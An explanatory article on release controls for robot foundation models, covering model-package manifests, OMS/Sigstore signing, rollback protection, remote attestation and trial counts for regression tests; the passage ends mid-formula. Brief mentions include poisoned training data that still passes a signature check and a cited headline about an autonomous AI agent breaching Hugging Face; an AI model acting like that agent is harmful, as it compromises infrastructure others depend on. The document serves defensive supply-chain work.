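# Signing, regression testing and adversarial testing as release controls for robot foundation models

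## Robot foundation models and what a release contains

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that controls robots or plans for them across many tasks. The term comes from language and vision, where developers train one large model on internet-scale data and then adapt it to particular tasks. Robot learning teams used to gather a limited dataset for one task and train a model for that task alone. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of this change, lists safety testing among the open problems, both before deployment and "as the model is updated throughout its lifecycle".

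Many parties can update a robot foundation model. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) published the code and weights of its model π0 so that others could fine-tune it, that is, continue training it on data from their own robots and tasks.

In an invented example, a warehouse uses a robot arm with a two-finger gripper to pick goods out of bins and put them in shipping boxes. The robot runs version 2.3 of its model, the incumbent. The warehouse has started to sell goods in clear plastic bags, which version 2.3 handles badly, so the developer has fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of bag picking and now proposes version 2.4, the candidate. A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from evidence whether the candidate may replace the incumbent. If version 2.4 picks bags well but drops more glass jars than version 2.3 did, picking jars is a regression, meaning a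 task on which the candidate does worse than the incumbent.

### From camera images to movement

The warehouse robot runs a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps images and an instruction directly to robot actions. The model runs in a loop, each time taking in the current camera images, the instruction and, in many designs, the robot's joint positions. A vision encoder cuts the images into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, while a tokenizer cuts the instruction into numbered fragments of text, called tokens. A large network, which developers usually adapt from a model trained on images and text from the internet, combines these inputs and produces an action. The model learned to do this mostly by imitating recordings of robots under human control.

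Robot foundation models differ in how they output actions. *HiVLA* (Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes single networks such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which emit actions as tokens one after another, from models such as π0 and GR00T N1.5, in which a vision-language network guides a separate "action expert". In the usual token scheme, described in *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026), an action is seven numbers: three for how far the hand shifts, three for how it turns and one for the gripper. Software scales each number to the range from −1 to 1 and divides that range into 256 equal bins, and the network predicts a bin for each number.

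π0.5, the successor of π0, starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk, a run of consecutive commands. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, ran it on a two-armed robot. The model predicted 50 steps at a time, and the robot carried out 25 of them, at 30 to 50 steps a second, before the model took in new images. For half a second or more, then, the arms moved on an old picture.

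A conventional controller still has to turn the model's output into motor commands. Jayaraj (2026), a robotics engineering executive, writes in the essay *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that industrial servo loops commonly run about a thousand times a second.

### Why nobody can read the difference between two versions

A programmer who receives a new version of ordinary software can compare it with the old one line by line and run each function on fixed inputs with known answers. Neither method works well for a VLA. Fine-tuning can alter billions of weights at once, and a list of the changes doesn't show what the arm will do differently. Fixed inputs are less useful than in ordinary software because the policy, the learned function that chooses the next action, is a probability distribution over actions. π0.5 starts from fresh noise each time, so the same input can produce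 slightly different movements, and a millimetre's difference at first contact can determine whether a jar stays upright or rolls.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast: a retrained skill "carries no changelog", so a developer has to judge it statistically, on episodes held out from training. In the paper's experiments, one method's peak success on a single simulated task ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. These policies learned by trial and error in simulation and were not VLAs, so the range may be different for VLAs. The variation is still a good reason to test the exact checkpoint (the saved weights) that will go on the robot, rather than rely on results from an earlier run of the same training recipe.

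Retraining can also change behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to change. All the tasks share the same weights, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the new demonstrations. If the data omits the old tasks, nothing in the training preserves the old behaviour. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Garg and colleagues measured it in simulation with a version of π0.5 that succeeded in 90.8% of attempts across ten tasks, such as opening a microwave and handing over a microphone. After they fine-tuned it on two block-stacking tasks, it stacked blocks in 93% of attempts. Its average success rate on the ten older tasks fell to 16.6%, with six of them at zero, a drop that a release test covering only block stacking would have missed.

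Their tests on a real robot gave more limited evidence for the same conclusion. The original model never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it in a container, but it moved on to the container in 5 of 20 trials. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, it never moved on to the container. In another test, they fine-tuned on human demonstrations of picking and placing, then asked the robot to push objects. Raters who did not know which model they were watching saw it attempt a push in 38% of the rated runs and pick the object up instead in 43%.

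Robot foundation models can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones if some of the earlier data is included in training. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on simulated tasks one after another. When they used only the newest task's data, π0's success on earlier tasks in one set fell by about 70 percentage points on average. When they also included a stored 20% of each earlier task's data, the drop disappeared. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, report the same pattern with real-world demonstrations. Forgetting was severe under plain sequential training, but results were robust when old data was included.

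So the size of the risk depends on how the developer made the candidate, and a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model often has no access to the data it was trained on. Version 2.4 needs testing on the jars as much as on the bags.

### One wrong file

A robot's behavior can change even when its weights stay identical bit for bit, because the weights are only one part of what runs. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe seven further components of such a robot: perception, planning, policy, kinematic control, execution, the middleware that passes messages between them, and outside infrastructure such as cloud services. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, treats two deployments as running the same policy only if they issue the same physical actions with the same probabilities in every situation. Matching weights and prompts are not enough to establish this.

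The best-studied gap is in the scaling statistics. Arms and tasks differ in how far they move per step, so training software converts every action to a common range. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give a common formula, here without the tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

z = 2 × (a − q01) / (q99 − q01) − 1

Here a is the physical action, q01 and q99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that action in a reference dataset, and z is the number the model learns to predict. On the robot, software runs the formula backwards:

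a = q01 + (z + 1) / 2 × (q99 − q01)

The percentiles are stored outside the network. The training framework *VLA Foundry* (2026), for instance, keeps them in a file called stats.json beside the training data. Other pipelines scale by mean and spread, or by minimum and maximum, as *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) explains. A release therefore has to record the scaling formula along with the numbers.

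Suppose that in the warehouse data the hand's vertical movement per step ranges from 1 cm down to 3 cm up. A move of half a centimetre upwards becomes z = −0.25. If the robot then loads a file from another arm, whose range is 2 cm down to 2 cm up, the same −0.25 becomes a move of half a centimetre downwards. These figures are invented, but Duan and colleagues describe the same reversal between two real datasets, Bridge and Berkeley-UR5.

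Tai tested what such a mix-up does to whole tasks. He converted recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, to scaled form. He then replayed them from the same starting positions, using either the right statistics file or one from a sibling dataset, which someone could easily copy by mistake. In one group of tasks, all 28 usable demonstrations succeeded with the right file, but only 8, 5 and 2 of the 28 succeeded with three different wrong files. In another group, success fell from 26 out of 26 to none.

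Shifting the statistics a quarter of the way towards the worst file in the first group did partial damage, leaving 17 successes out of 28. This worries me less than it might, because a verifier can compute the size of the shift from the two files alone before anything moves.

These were replays in a simulator, with no model using observations of the scene to correct the motion. Hong and colleagues tested real arms under live control. They trained π0.5 on sequences of five tasks, scaling each task's data by its own statistics. With the same training protocol, the robot averaged 62.0 points out of 100 when it ran each task with that task's statistics, and 25.9 when it ran every task with the first task's statistics. The statistics scale both the joint positions going into the model and the actions coming out, so the drop reflects both.

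### The rest of the package

Camera angle also affects performance. When Garg and colleagues turned one simulated camera to point straight down and changed nothing else, the success rate on the ten tasks fell from 90.8% to 51.6%.

Timing can matter as much. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested π0.5 in simulation with a target moving at 10 cm a second and each prediction arriving 200 milliseconds late. The model succeeded in 48.5% of attempts under synchronous execution, where the robot waits for the model, and in 81.5% when the software let the robot keep moving during the computation. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a report on a deployment platform, counts observation timestamps, communication latency and failure handling as part of the deployment interface. The onboard computer belongs on that list too, because the model and sensors compete for memory bandwidth and the resulting delays can cause missed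 control deadlines, according to the survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026).

A release package is the weights plus every other file and setting that determines how the robot behaves. For the bin-picking robot, it would have to specify at least the items below. The faults in the last column are illustrative.

| Item | What it determines | A fault that leaves the main weights identical |
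|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The learned function; an adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a base model | An adapter trained for another customer's bins |
| Input and action scaling statistics | Conversion between physical units and the model's range | A file from another arm |
| Tokenizer | Which numbers stand for which words and, in some models, which movements | An edition that numbers the words differently |
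| Camera layout | Which views the model receives, from where and in what order | Wrist and overhead images swapped |
| Control frequency and chunk length | How fast commands reach the arm and how long it moves between looks | Commands recorded at 30 a second, played at 50 |
| Prompts | The exact wording of each instruction | "Grab the bag" in place of "pick up the bag" |
| Inference software and computer | Image preparation, numerical precision, handling of delay | An update that makes the arm pause for each prediction |
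| Firmware and controller settings | How the arm carries out a command | Opposite conventions for open and closed |
| Safety limits | Permitted speed, force and workspace | A speed cap that delays the grip until the jar has rolled |

The version number should identify this whole package. If "2.4" refers only to a weights file, two robots can both run 2.4 and behave differently. Tai wants the manifest, which lists everything in the package, to include the scaling record with its own version and digest. A digest is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. Digests work only for files, so for a camera bracket the manifest can give only the intended position, and a technician has to measure the actual one. Jayaraj reports that camera geometry, gripper compliance and fixtures all change at customer sites after sign-off.

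The same drift limits rollback, the return to an earlier version. Reinstalling version 2.3 restores its files, but Qin and colleagues point out that the old parameters suited an environment that may have changed since.

### Three controls and a claim

The developer of version 2.4 has three controls to apply before release. In signing, the developer puts a cryptographic signature on the manifest, and the robot checks it to confirm that it has the intended files. Regression testing compares version 2.4 with version 2.3 on recorded and repeated tasks to find out whether the new version is worse. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers look for things that make version 2.4 fail, such as glare on the plastic or an oddly worded instruction.

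The scaling file illustrates why signing and regression testing cannot replace each other. If only the weights were signed, a robot that had loaded another arm's statistics would still pass the signature check. Signing the full manifest would catch that swap, but if the developer had packed the wrong file before signing, the check would succeed and the robot would run with the wrong file. A regression test of the complete package would probably expose that error, given how large the measured effects are. But the test result applies only to the package that was tested, so the warehouse can rely on it only if it knows that its own robot runs the same package.

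Assurance here means justified confidence in a stated claim about a stated robot, task and setting. For example, evidence can support or refute the claim that "on this model of arm, with these cameras, picking the warehouse's current goods from its standard bins, version 2.4 drops no more items than version 2.3". "Version 2.4 is safe" is too vague to test. The qualifications matter. When Garg and colleagues first ran π0.5 on their own robot without fine-tuning, it reached for the right cube in 80% of trials but never grasped it. They suspect the cause was differences in the grippers and in the position of the top camera.

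## What a signature on a model release proves

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular private key. The signer uses that key to compute the signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single bit of the file changes, the check fails. For the bin-picking robot, a valid signature on version 2.4 means that the warehouse has the package the developer signed, but it isn't evidence of how many jars the robot will drop.

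Publishers have signed ordinary software for decades. A model release is harder to sign because it consists of many files, some tens of gigabytes in size, which work only in the right combination. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched a signing tool for models in April 2025 and published the format that June as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers all the files, including weights, configuration files and tokenizers. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

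### From a folder of files to one signature

The tool first computes a digest of every file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the digest is 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. To save time, the tool can cut large files into pieces and work on them in parallel. It then writes the manifest, which pairs the path of each file with its digest, and the developer signs it:

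dᵢ = H(fileᵢ)

M = [(path₁, d₁), (path₂, d₂), …, (pathₙ, dₙ)]

s = Sign(private key, M)

A verifier accepts the package only if the signature is valid for the manifest under the public key and newly computed digests of the files on disk match those in the manifest at every path.

A verifier needs to check each file's path as well as its digest. Suppose a two-armed robot has one scaling file for each arm and someone swaps their names. Both digests still appear in the manifest, so a verifier that only looked for each digest somewhere in the list would accept the package. A developer's note on an earlier form of the format, *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, warned of this case and of deleted files. Signing each file separately causes a similar problem. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that a user could then combine validly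 signed files from different releases into a package that the developer never assembled.

Before signing, the tool puts the manifest into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for claims about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement contains a subject with a digest, a claim called the predicate, and a "predicate type" that identifies the kind of claim. In OMS, the predicate identifies all the components of the model, according to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*. The same format can also hold a claim about a test result.

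The statement and the signature then go into one envelope, so nobody has to keep two files in sync. The envelope goes inside a Sigstore bundle, a format designed by the open-source signing project Sigstore. The bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

### Checking version 2.4

Suppose the developer signs version 2.4 under the invented address releases@picker.example. To check the signature, the warehouse's update software needs the package, the bundle, the address it expects and the name of the login service that confirms that address. The warehouse has to supply the last two itself. Anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name, so software that accepted any valid signature would let an impostor's package through. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for users of the company's Granite models, lists both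 the IBM address and the IBM login service that a genuine signature must carry.

Suppose someone replaces version 2.4's scaling file with one from another arm. The tool first checks the signature on the manifest, which is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed. It then computes each file's digest and rejects the whole package because the scaling file's digest doesn't match the one in the manifest.

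Red Hat demonstrated the rejection with a language model. After its engineers deleted one configuration file, the tool printed "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". That wording is misleading, because the problem was the missing file rather than the signature. According to the project's change log, Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the tool added details of the cause. With those details, a warehouse engineer could go straight to the scaling file and would have less reason to suspect a forged release.

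Other events lead to other results.

| Event | Result of checking the signature |
|---|---|
| Someone deletes or renames a file in the package | Fails |
| Someone adds an unsigned adapter to the folder | Fails, unless the operator has told the tool to ignore unsigned files |
| The developer packs the wrong scaling file and then signs | Passes |
| The robot's software reads its scaling file from outside the package | Passes, whatever that file contains |
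| The developer trains on poisoned data without knowing it and signs the model | Passes |
| A technician remounts the camera at another angle | Passes |
| Someone reinstalls version 2.3 with its original signature | Passes, if the updater accepts any version from this developer |

Training software may keep the scaling file beside the training data, so the developer has to copy it into the release folder before signing. A signer can also leave files out deliberately, as the documentation's example does with a README. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has listed the omitted files so that the verifier can skip them automatically. Omitting a README is harmless, but the warehouse should read the list, because the verifier would not check a scaling file that appears on it.

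The verification tool can also have bugs. In an early release, the command-line program could fail to verify a signature but still print that verification had passed and return the exit code for success. An automatic updater relying on that code would have installed the package anyway. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labeled "alpha" in October 2025, and IBM calls its own use of model signing experimental. An easy precaution is to periodically give the robot's updater a deliberately altered package and confirm that it refuses to install it.

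### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Traditionally, the developer creates one pair of keys, installs the public key on every robot and guards the private key for years. This is simple and works without an internet connection. But anyone who steals the private key can sign any package, and the robots will accept it until someone replaces the public key on each one. The signing tool supports hardware devices that hold the private key and make it harder to copy.

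*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS. It is generally careful, but it wrongly gives the SolarWinds attack as an example of a leaked key. In that attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders altered the company's software during the build, and the company then signed the result with its own key. Better protection for the key would not have helped. The attack instead supports CoSAI's other advice, to sign as early as possible and to keep signed records of how a package was made.

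Sigstore offers an alternative to the long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the sequence:

1. The developer, or the automated training system, logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that binds a signing key to this identity. It is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The developer signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete.
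4. The bundle takes a copy of the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

A robot can check this signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry records the time of signing. The bundle includes the proof, so the robot shouldn't need to contact the log for each check.

The developer no longer has to guard a key for years, but the login account now needs the same protection. Whoever controls the account, or the automated system that holds the identity, can obtain a certificate and sign a false release. The public log makes this visible but doesn't prevent it, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own names. If the developer's staff check the log on Monday, a robot that updated on Saturday may already be running the false release. Waiting a day or two between publication and installation would give staff time to notice a false release,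 but it would also delay repairs. A company that doesn't want to reveal its release schedule can run a private Sigstore service, but it then has to decide who monitors the log.

NVIDIA signs models with its own certificate. According to its post *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between those two points. NVIDIA's post shows a signed copy of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta trained. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the company that packaged and published that copy. A user who wanted proof of Meta's involvement would need a signature from Meta.

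The public certificate also has to reach the robot without being tampered with. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users download it from the catalogue's own service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both the model and the certificate, so installing the certificate on the robot in advance would be safer.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model during upload using the uploader's identity on the site. This should help with impostor accounts, and developers have nothing new to learn, but the customer has to trust the site. If the developer signs before uploading, CoSAI is right that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. But when the site vouches for the account and produces the signature, intruders on the site could sign an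 altered model in the developer's name, and the customer would again depend on someone noticing the entry in the log.

### Signed claims about training and test scores

CoSAI sorts the claims that a party can sign into three kinds. For the bin-picking robot they might read as follows, each with the words "as attested by" and a name at the end:

- An integrity claim: version 2.4 has this digest.
- A provenance claim: the developer made version 2.4 by fine-tuning version 2.3 on these demonstrations, with this training code.
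- A claim about some other property: version 2.4 dropped 3 jars in 200 picks.

The warehouse can check the integrity claim by computing the digest. It can't check provenance itself, because it would need the data and computers to repeat the training, and different random seeds could produce different weights anyway. It therefore relies on the word of whoever ran the training. A statement issued automatically by the training system is somewhat better than one an employee writes afterwards, since a forger would have to get into that system.

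The signature on the claim of 3 dropped jars proves that the developer made the claim and that nobody has edited it since. It would still verify if the developer had invented the number, tested another checkpoint by mistake, counted cracked jars as successes, or run the test five times and signed the best result. Tamper-evident logs of the 200 picks would at least let an auditor examine more than the total.

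CoSAI relies on reputation to address false claims, since a customer who catches a signer in one will trust that signer less. It also says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If version 2.4 injured a worker, the signature would help establish which company had released it.

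An honest evaluator may also be unable to sign the claim that a customer wants. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) presents an online service with ten real robots, on which outside teams test their models on 30 tabletop tasks. The teams never hand over their models. Each model runs on its owner's computer, which receives camera images over the internet and sends back movements. The organisers consider it extremely hard to get a submitted model running correctly on someone else's machines, and packaging the model with its software had not solved the problem in competitions they had entered. Some control methods also need exact timing that a simpler interface would not allow.

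RoboChallenge's organisers acknowledge that they cannot check which model a participant ran. A team could enter one general model and secretly use a different, specially tuned one for each task, or even have a person steer the robot. The organisers trust the participants and encourage them to release their models and code. If RoboChallenge signed its results, the signature would prove that the service had recorded a certain score under a certain name. The service could not honestly tie the score to a digest of the model file, because it never had the file.

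*RoboDojo* (2026), another robot benchmark, partly addresses this problem. It covers simulated and real robots and lets teams connect a remote server for private evaluation, but it publishes a result on its leaderboard only after the team has provided the evaluated checkpoint, configuration files and code. A team could still supply a different checkpoint from the one it ran, so the rule depends on someone being willing to run the supplied checkpoint again. *RoboArena* (2025), a framework for evaluating robot policies at many sites, leaves protection against tampering to future work.

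A model's score can also stay on record after the model has changed. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, compared conventions for registering models and software tools. None tied a measured score to the exact version that achieved it, and none cancelled the score when someone retrained the weights under the same name. Yu's own registry stores a reference to the tested version with each measurement. When the reference changes, the registry marks the tool as not validated since retraining and shows the old score only as history. A signed verifier also caught all six kinds of tampering that Yu tried. The evidence for the registry itself is thin, because it had never run in a logged round of training and no retraining had yet triggered the rule.

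The developer of version 2.4 can get the same protection with a small change to the signed statement. CoSAI suggests computing a root digest, a single fingerprint for the entire manifest. If the tester names that digest as the subject of the statement about the 200 picks, the result can't be carried over unnoticed to version 2.4.1 or to a package with a different scaling file.

CoSAI also describes three maturity levels for organisations that sign models. At level 1, the developer signs the package as an opaque object, which lets users verify its integrity and the signer's identity. Level 2 links signatures into a chain. The record for version 2.4 would refer to the signed version 2.3 and, further back, to the base model. If someone found a fault in the base model, the developer could then trace every release built on it. The chain is incomplete if the base model is unsigned.

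At level 3, statements about data, training and tests have a standard structure that software can read, and the customer's systems enforce rules on them. The warehouse could set its updater to refuse any package without a regression test result from a named laboratory. In late 2025, OMS was mainly a level 1 tool, and support for signed provenance was still planned. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue on the project's tracker, ralphbean asked how model signatures should relate to build records and lists of components, which can come as separate statements. A level 3 updater would have to collect these and check that they all concern the same package.

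### Between the signed file and the moving arm

The robot often runs a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model onto an onboard computer, engineers may quantize it, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. They may also convert it to another format or compile it for a particular chip. Each step produces a new file with a new digest, so the old signature doesn't cover it. CoSAI therefore says that the producer must sign again after every such change.

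Signing a converted model is easy when the conversion happens at the developer's site. The developer signs the converted package and adds a provenance statement that links it to the original. Signing is harder when the model is compiled on the robot, because the output can depend on the chip and its software version. Two robots may produce different files from the same input, so no one can sign those files in advance. The developer could instead compile once for each model of onboard computer and ship the results. Otherwise, the robot's updater could verify the original, compile it and sign a record of the output with that robot's own key.

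The signature doesn't show that the converted model behaves like the original. Quantization changes the numbers in the network, so the regression test has to run on the converted file.

In an Internet-Draft (a proposal to the body that sets internet standards), Sharif lists quantization among the stages at which someone could tamper with a model or substitute another. Sharif also notes that an encrypted connection protects a model only during download.

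#### Old versions with good signatures

An OMS signature shows who released a package but not whether it is still current. Suppose the developer withdrew version 2.2 because it closed the gripper too hard. The signature on 2.2 remains valid, so if an attacker or a badly configured server offers that version again, the robot will still find the right identity and matching digests.

The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates, guards against outdated releases with signed lists that the publisher renews. One list contains the names and digests of the available files. A snapshot records the current version number of every list, and a timestamp points to the latest snapshot and expires after a short time. The robot stores the highest version numbers it has accepted and refuses lower ones, so an attacker can't pass off an old list as current. If an attacker blocks updates altogether,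 the timestamp expires and the updater can raise an alarm. The publisher can use separate keys to sign the lists, the snapshot and the timestamp, and keep the most important keys offline.

The version numbers belong to the lists, not the models, so the developer can still deliberately roll back by signing a new list that offers version 2.3, which an attacker without the keys can't do.

Uptane adapts this design to cars, whose many small computers run software from different suppliers. It uses two servers. An image repository holds signed records of all genuine software, and a director selects what each vehicle should install, based on an inventory the vehicle has signed. The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if the records from both servers match, so an intruder who took over the director alone could not make the car install a forged file.

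The idea would suit robots well, since the model, the arm's firmware and the safety limits may be on separate computers and need to match. Someone still has to test which combinations work.

#### From download to memory

CoSAI recommends checking the package immediately after download and, ideally, again just before the software loads it into memory. Weeks can pass between download and loading, and a technician, a failing disk or malicious software could change a file in that time. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a check each time the model is put into use.

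Checking the signature seems to add little to a robot's start-up time. A model with three billion weights at two bytes each takes up 6 GB, so the check adds six seconds if the computer can read and hash 1 GB a second. For data centres, Sigstore has published a tool that validates signed models on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers (*Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*). A robot needs an equivalent in its start-up sequence.

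A signature check at loading time is only as trustworthy as the program that performs it. Secure boot can protect that program. When the robot starts, code built into the hardware verifies the signature on the first piece of software, which verifies the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Ordinary secure boot may stop there, so the manufacturer has to extend the chain to the program that checks the model.

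Remote attestation lets somebody else find out what the robot loaded. Despite the similar name, it differs from a signed statement about a model, a distinction that SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for software supply chains, makes explicitly. A security chip on the robot keeps a register r. Before a program or file loads, the robot computes its digest d and the chip updates the register:

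r_new = H(r_old ‖ d)

The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the two values before computing the new digest. Software can't set the register to a value of its choice, so in practice the final value depends on everything loaded and the order in which it was loaded. A server then sends the robot a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the register. The server compares the result with the value it expects for version 2.4. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old answer.

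This narrows the gap considerably, provided that the robot measures the model package as well as the operating system. The robot takes the measurement when it loads the model, so the register stays the same if an intruder later changes the model in memory.

### Weaknesses outside the model file

Some documented attacks on robots leave the model unchanged. Gong and colleagues classify one research demonstration, which used a trojanized SROS2 package, as an attack on the robot's software supply chain. SROS2 is a set of security tools for Robot Operating System 2, which many robots use to pass messages between programs. The package leaked the credentials that programs on the robot use to recognise one another, and anyone who held them could send commands that the robot accepted as genuine. On the bin-picking robot, the signature on version 2.4 would have remained valid during such an attack.

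In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a more direct weakness in four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. A flaw in the Bluetooth service for setting up Wi-Fi let someone within radio range take full control of a robot's operating system, and a compromised robot could then attack others nearby. An intruder with that much control can replace a model after the signature check or turn the check off. Secure boot might expose the altered software at the next restart, but it would not stop the intruder before then.

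Opening a model file can be dangerous because some model formats let an attacker hide program code in the file (Google, 2025). The robot should therefore verify the whole package before loading any of it. A signature from a careless publisher doesn't make such a file safe, so the warehouse also needs a rule about formats. CoSAI gives the example of a policy of refusing any model saved in pickle, a Python format that can run code on loading.

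Customers also depend on the sites that host models. After intruders broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). If a developer signs a model before uploading it, a customer can check a downloaded copy without relying on the host's investigation.

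## How many trials a regression test needs

A regression test compares how often versions 2.3 and 2.4 succeed at the same tasks, but luck affects every episode. Suppose each version tries to pick 20 jars, and 2.3 succeeds 18 times while 2.4 succeeds 15 times. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in 2.3's favour in about one such test in seven, so a conventional significance test would report no significant difference. A hurried developer may take that result as permission to release, even though a test with 20 episodes per version would miss a real drop from 90% to 75% about two times in three.

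Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting, partly because a person has to reset the scene after each attempt.

### Better, no worse, or rarely harmful

The warehouse operator needs three separate tests to show that version 2.4 picks bags better than before, picks jars about as well as before, and rarely breaks a jar.

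Write p_new and p_old for the true success rates of the two versions, meaning the rates over a very large number of episodes, and p̂_new and p̂_old for the rates in the test. With n episodes per version, the standard error measures how much the difference between the observed rates varies by chance:

SE = √{ [p̂_new(1 − p̂_new) + p̂_old(1 − p̂_old)] / n }

For the bags, the developer declares version 2.4 better if

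(p̂_new − p̂_old) / SE > 1.645

If version 2.4 is in fact no better, it will pass this test at most about 5% of the time. The number of episodes per version depends on the size of the improvement:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_new(1 − p_new) + p_old(1 − p_old)] / (p_new − p_old)²

The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists. If fine-tuning raises success on bags from 60% to 80%, about 62 episodes per version are enough.

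The jars need a no-worse test, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The warehouse first sets a margin δ, the largest loss it would tolerate. Version 2.4 passes if

p̂_new − p̂_old − 1.645 × SE > −δ

When both versions truly succeed at the same rate p, the number of episodes per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With 90% success and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 445 episodes per version. At two minutes per episode, including the reset, testing both versions on one robot would take about 30 hours. Suppose version 2.3 succeeds in 400 of its 445 episodes. Version 2.4 passes with 395 successes, because the lower limit on the difference is −4.5 points, and fails with 390, because the limit is −5.7.

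In a no-worse test, the 5% error is the chance of approving a version that is worse by the full margin. The burden of proof is now on the developer to show that the new version is not worse by that much. Running too few episodes therefore makes approval less likely, whereas it makes approval more likely in a test that looks for a significant drop, so a developer no longer gains by testing too little.

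Small changes in the assumptions alter the cost a great deal:

| True success rates | Margin | Power | Episodes per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 5 points | 80% | 445 |
| Both 90% | 5 points | 90% | 617 |
| Both 90% | 10 points | 80% | 111 |
| Both 90% | 2 points | 80% | 2,782 |
| Both 50% | 5 points | 80% | 1,237 |
| 2.3 at 90%, 2.4 at 89% | 5 points | 80% | 726 |

Choosing the margin takes judgment that no formula can replace. If the warehouse picks 10,000 jars a week, a loss of 5 percentage points means 500 more failed picks, and someone has to decide whether better bag handling is worth that. Power also matters commercially, because a gate with 80% power rejects one in five candidates that are as good as the incumbent. Qin and colleagues' simulated gate rejected 22.5% of clean candidates.

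For broken jars, the developer needs an upper limit on how often version 2.4 breaks one, whatever version 2.3 did. If no jar breaks in n episodes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes n test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the rate at which n clean episodes would happen only 5% of the time. The bound is 4.9% for 60 clean episodes and 1.0% for 300, or roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. A robot that breaks one jar in a hundred has a 55% chance of getting through 60 episodes without an accident.

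The developer needs about 3,000 clean episodes to put the bound below one in a thousand, and about 30,000 to put it below one in ten thousand. The same arithmetic explains why developers of driverless cars would need to cover enormous distances to show safety through test driving alone.

If some jars break, the upper bound is the breakage rate at which that many or fewer would break 5% of the time. One broken jar in 300 gives an upper bound of 1.6%. For the signed claim of 3 dropped jars in 200 picks, the observed rate is 1.5% and the bound is 3.8%.

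These are exact bounds, computed from the binomial distribution. The usual approximation, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, assumes a large sample and is unreliable when there are few episodes or the rate is close to 0 or 100%. After zero breakages in 60 episodes, it gives an interval containing only 0%. For 18 successes in 20, its upper limit is above 100%, while the exact 95% interval is 68% to 99%. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) warn in *AnyRank* that common methods in robotics rely on such large-sample assumptions when the samples are small.

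### Which episodes count

All these figures rest on the assumptions that episodes are independent and that they are sampled from the work the robot will actually do. Hardware tests often violate both assumptions.

Episodes are not independent if they share something that affects the outcome, such as a worn gripper pad or a bin layout that the tester uses again and again. For a single version's success rate, n episodes made up of m attempts at each layout are worth only about

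n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

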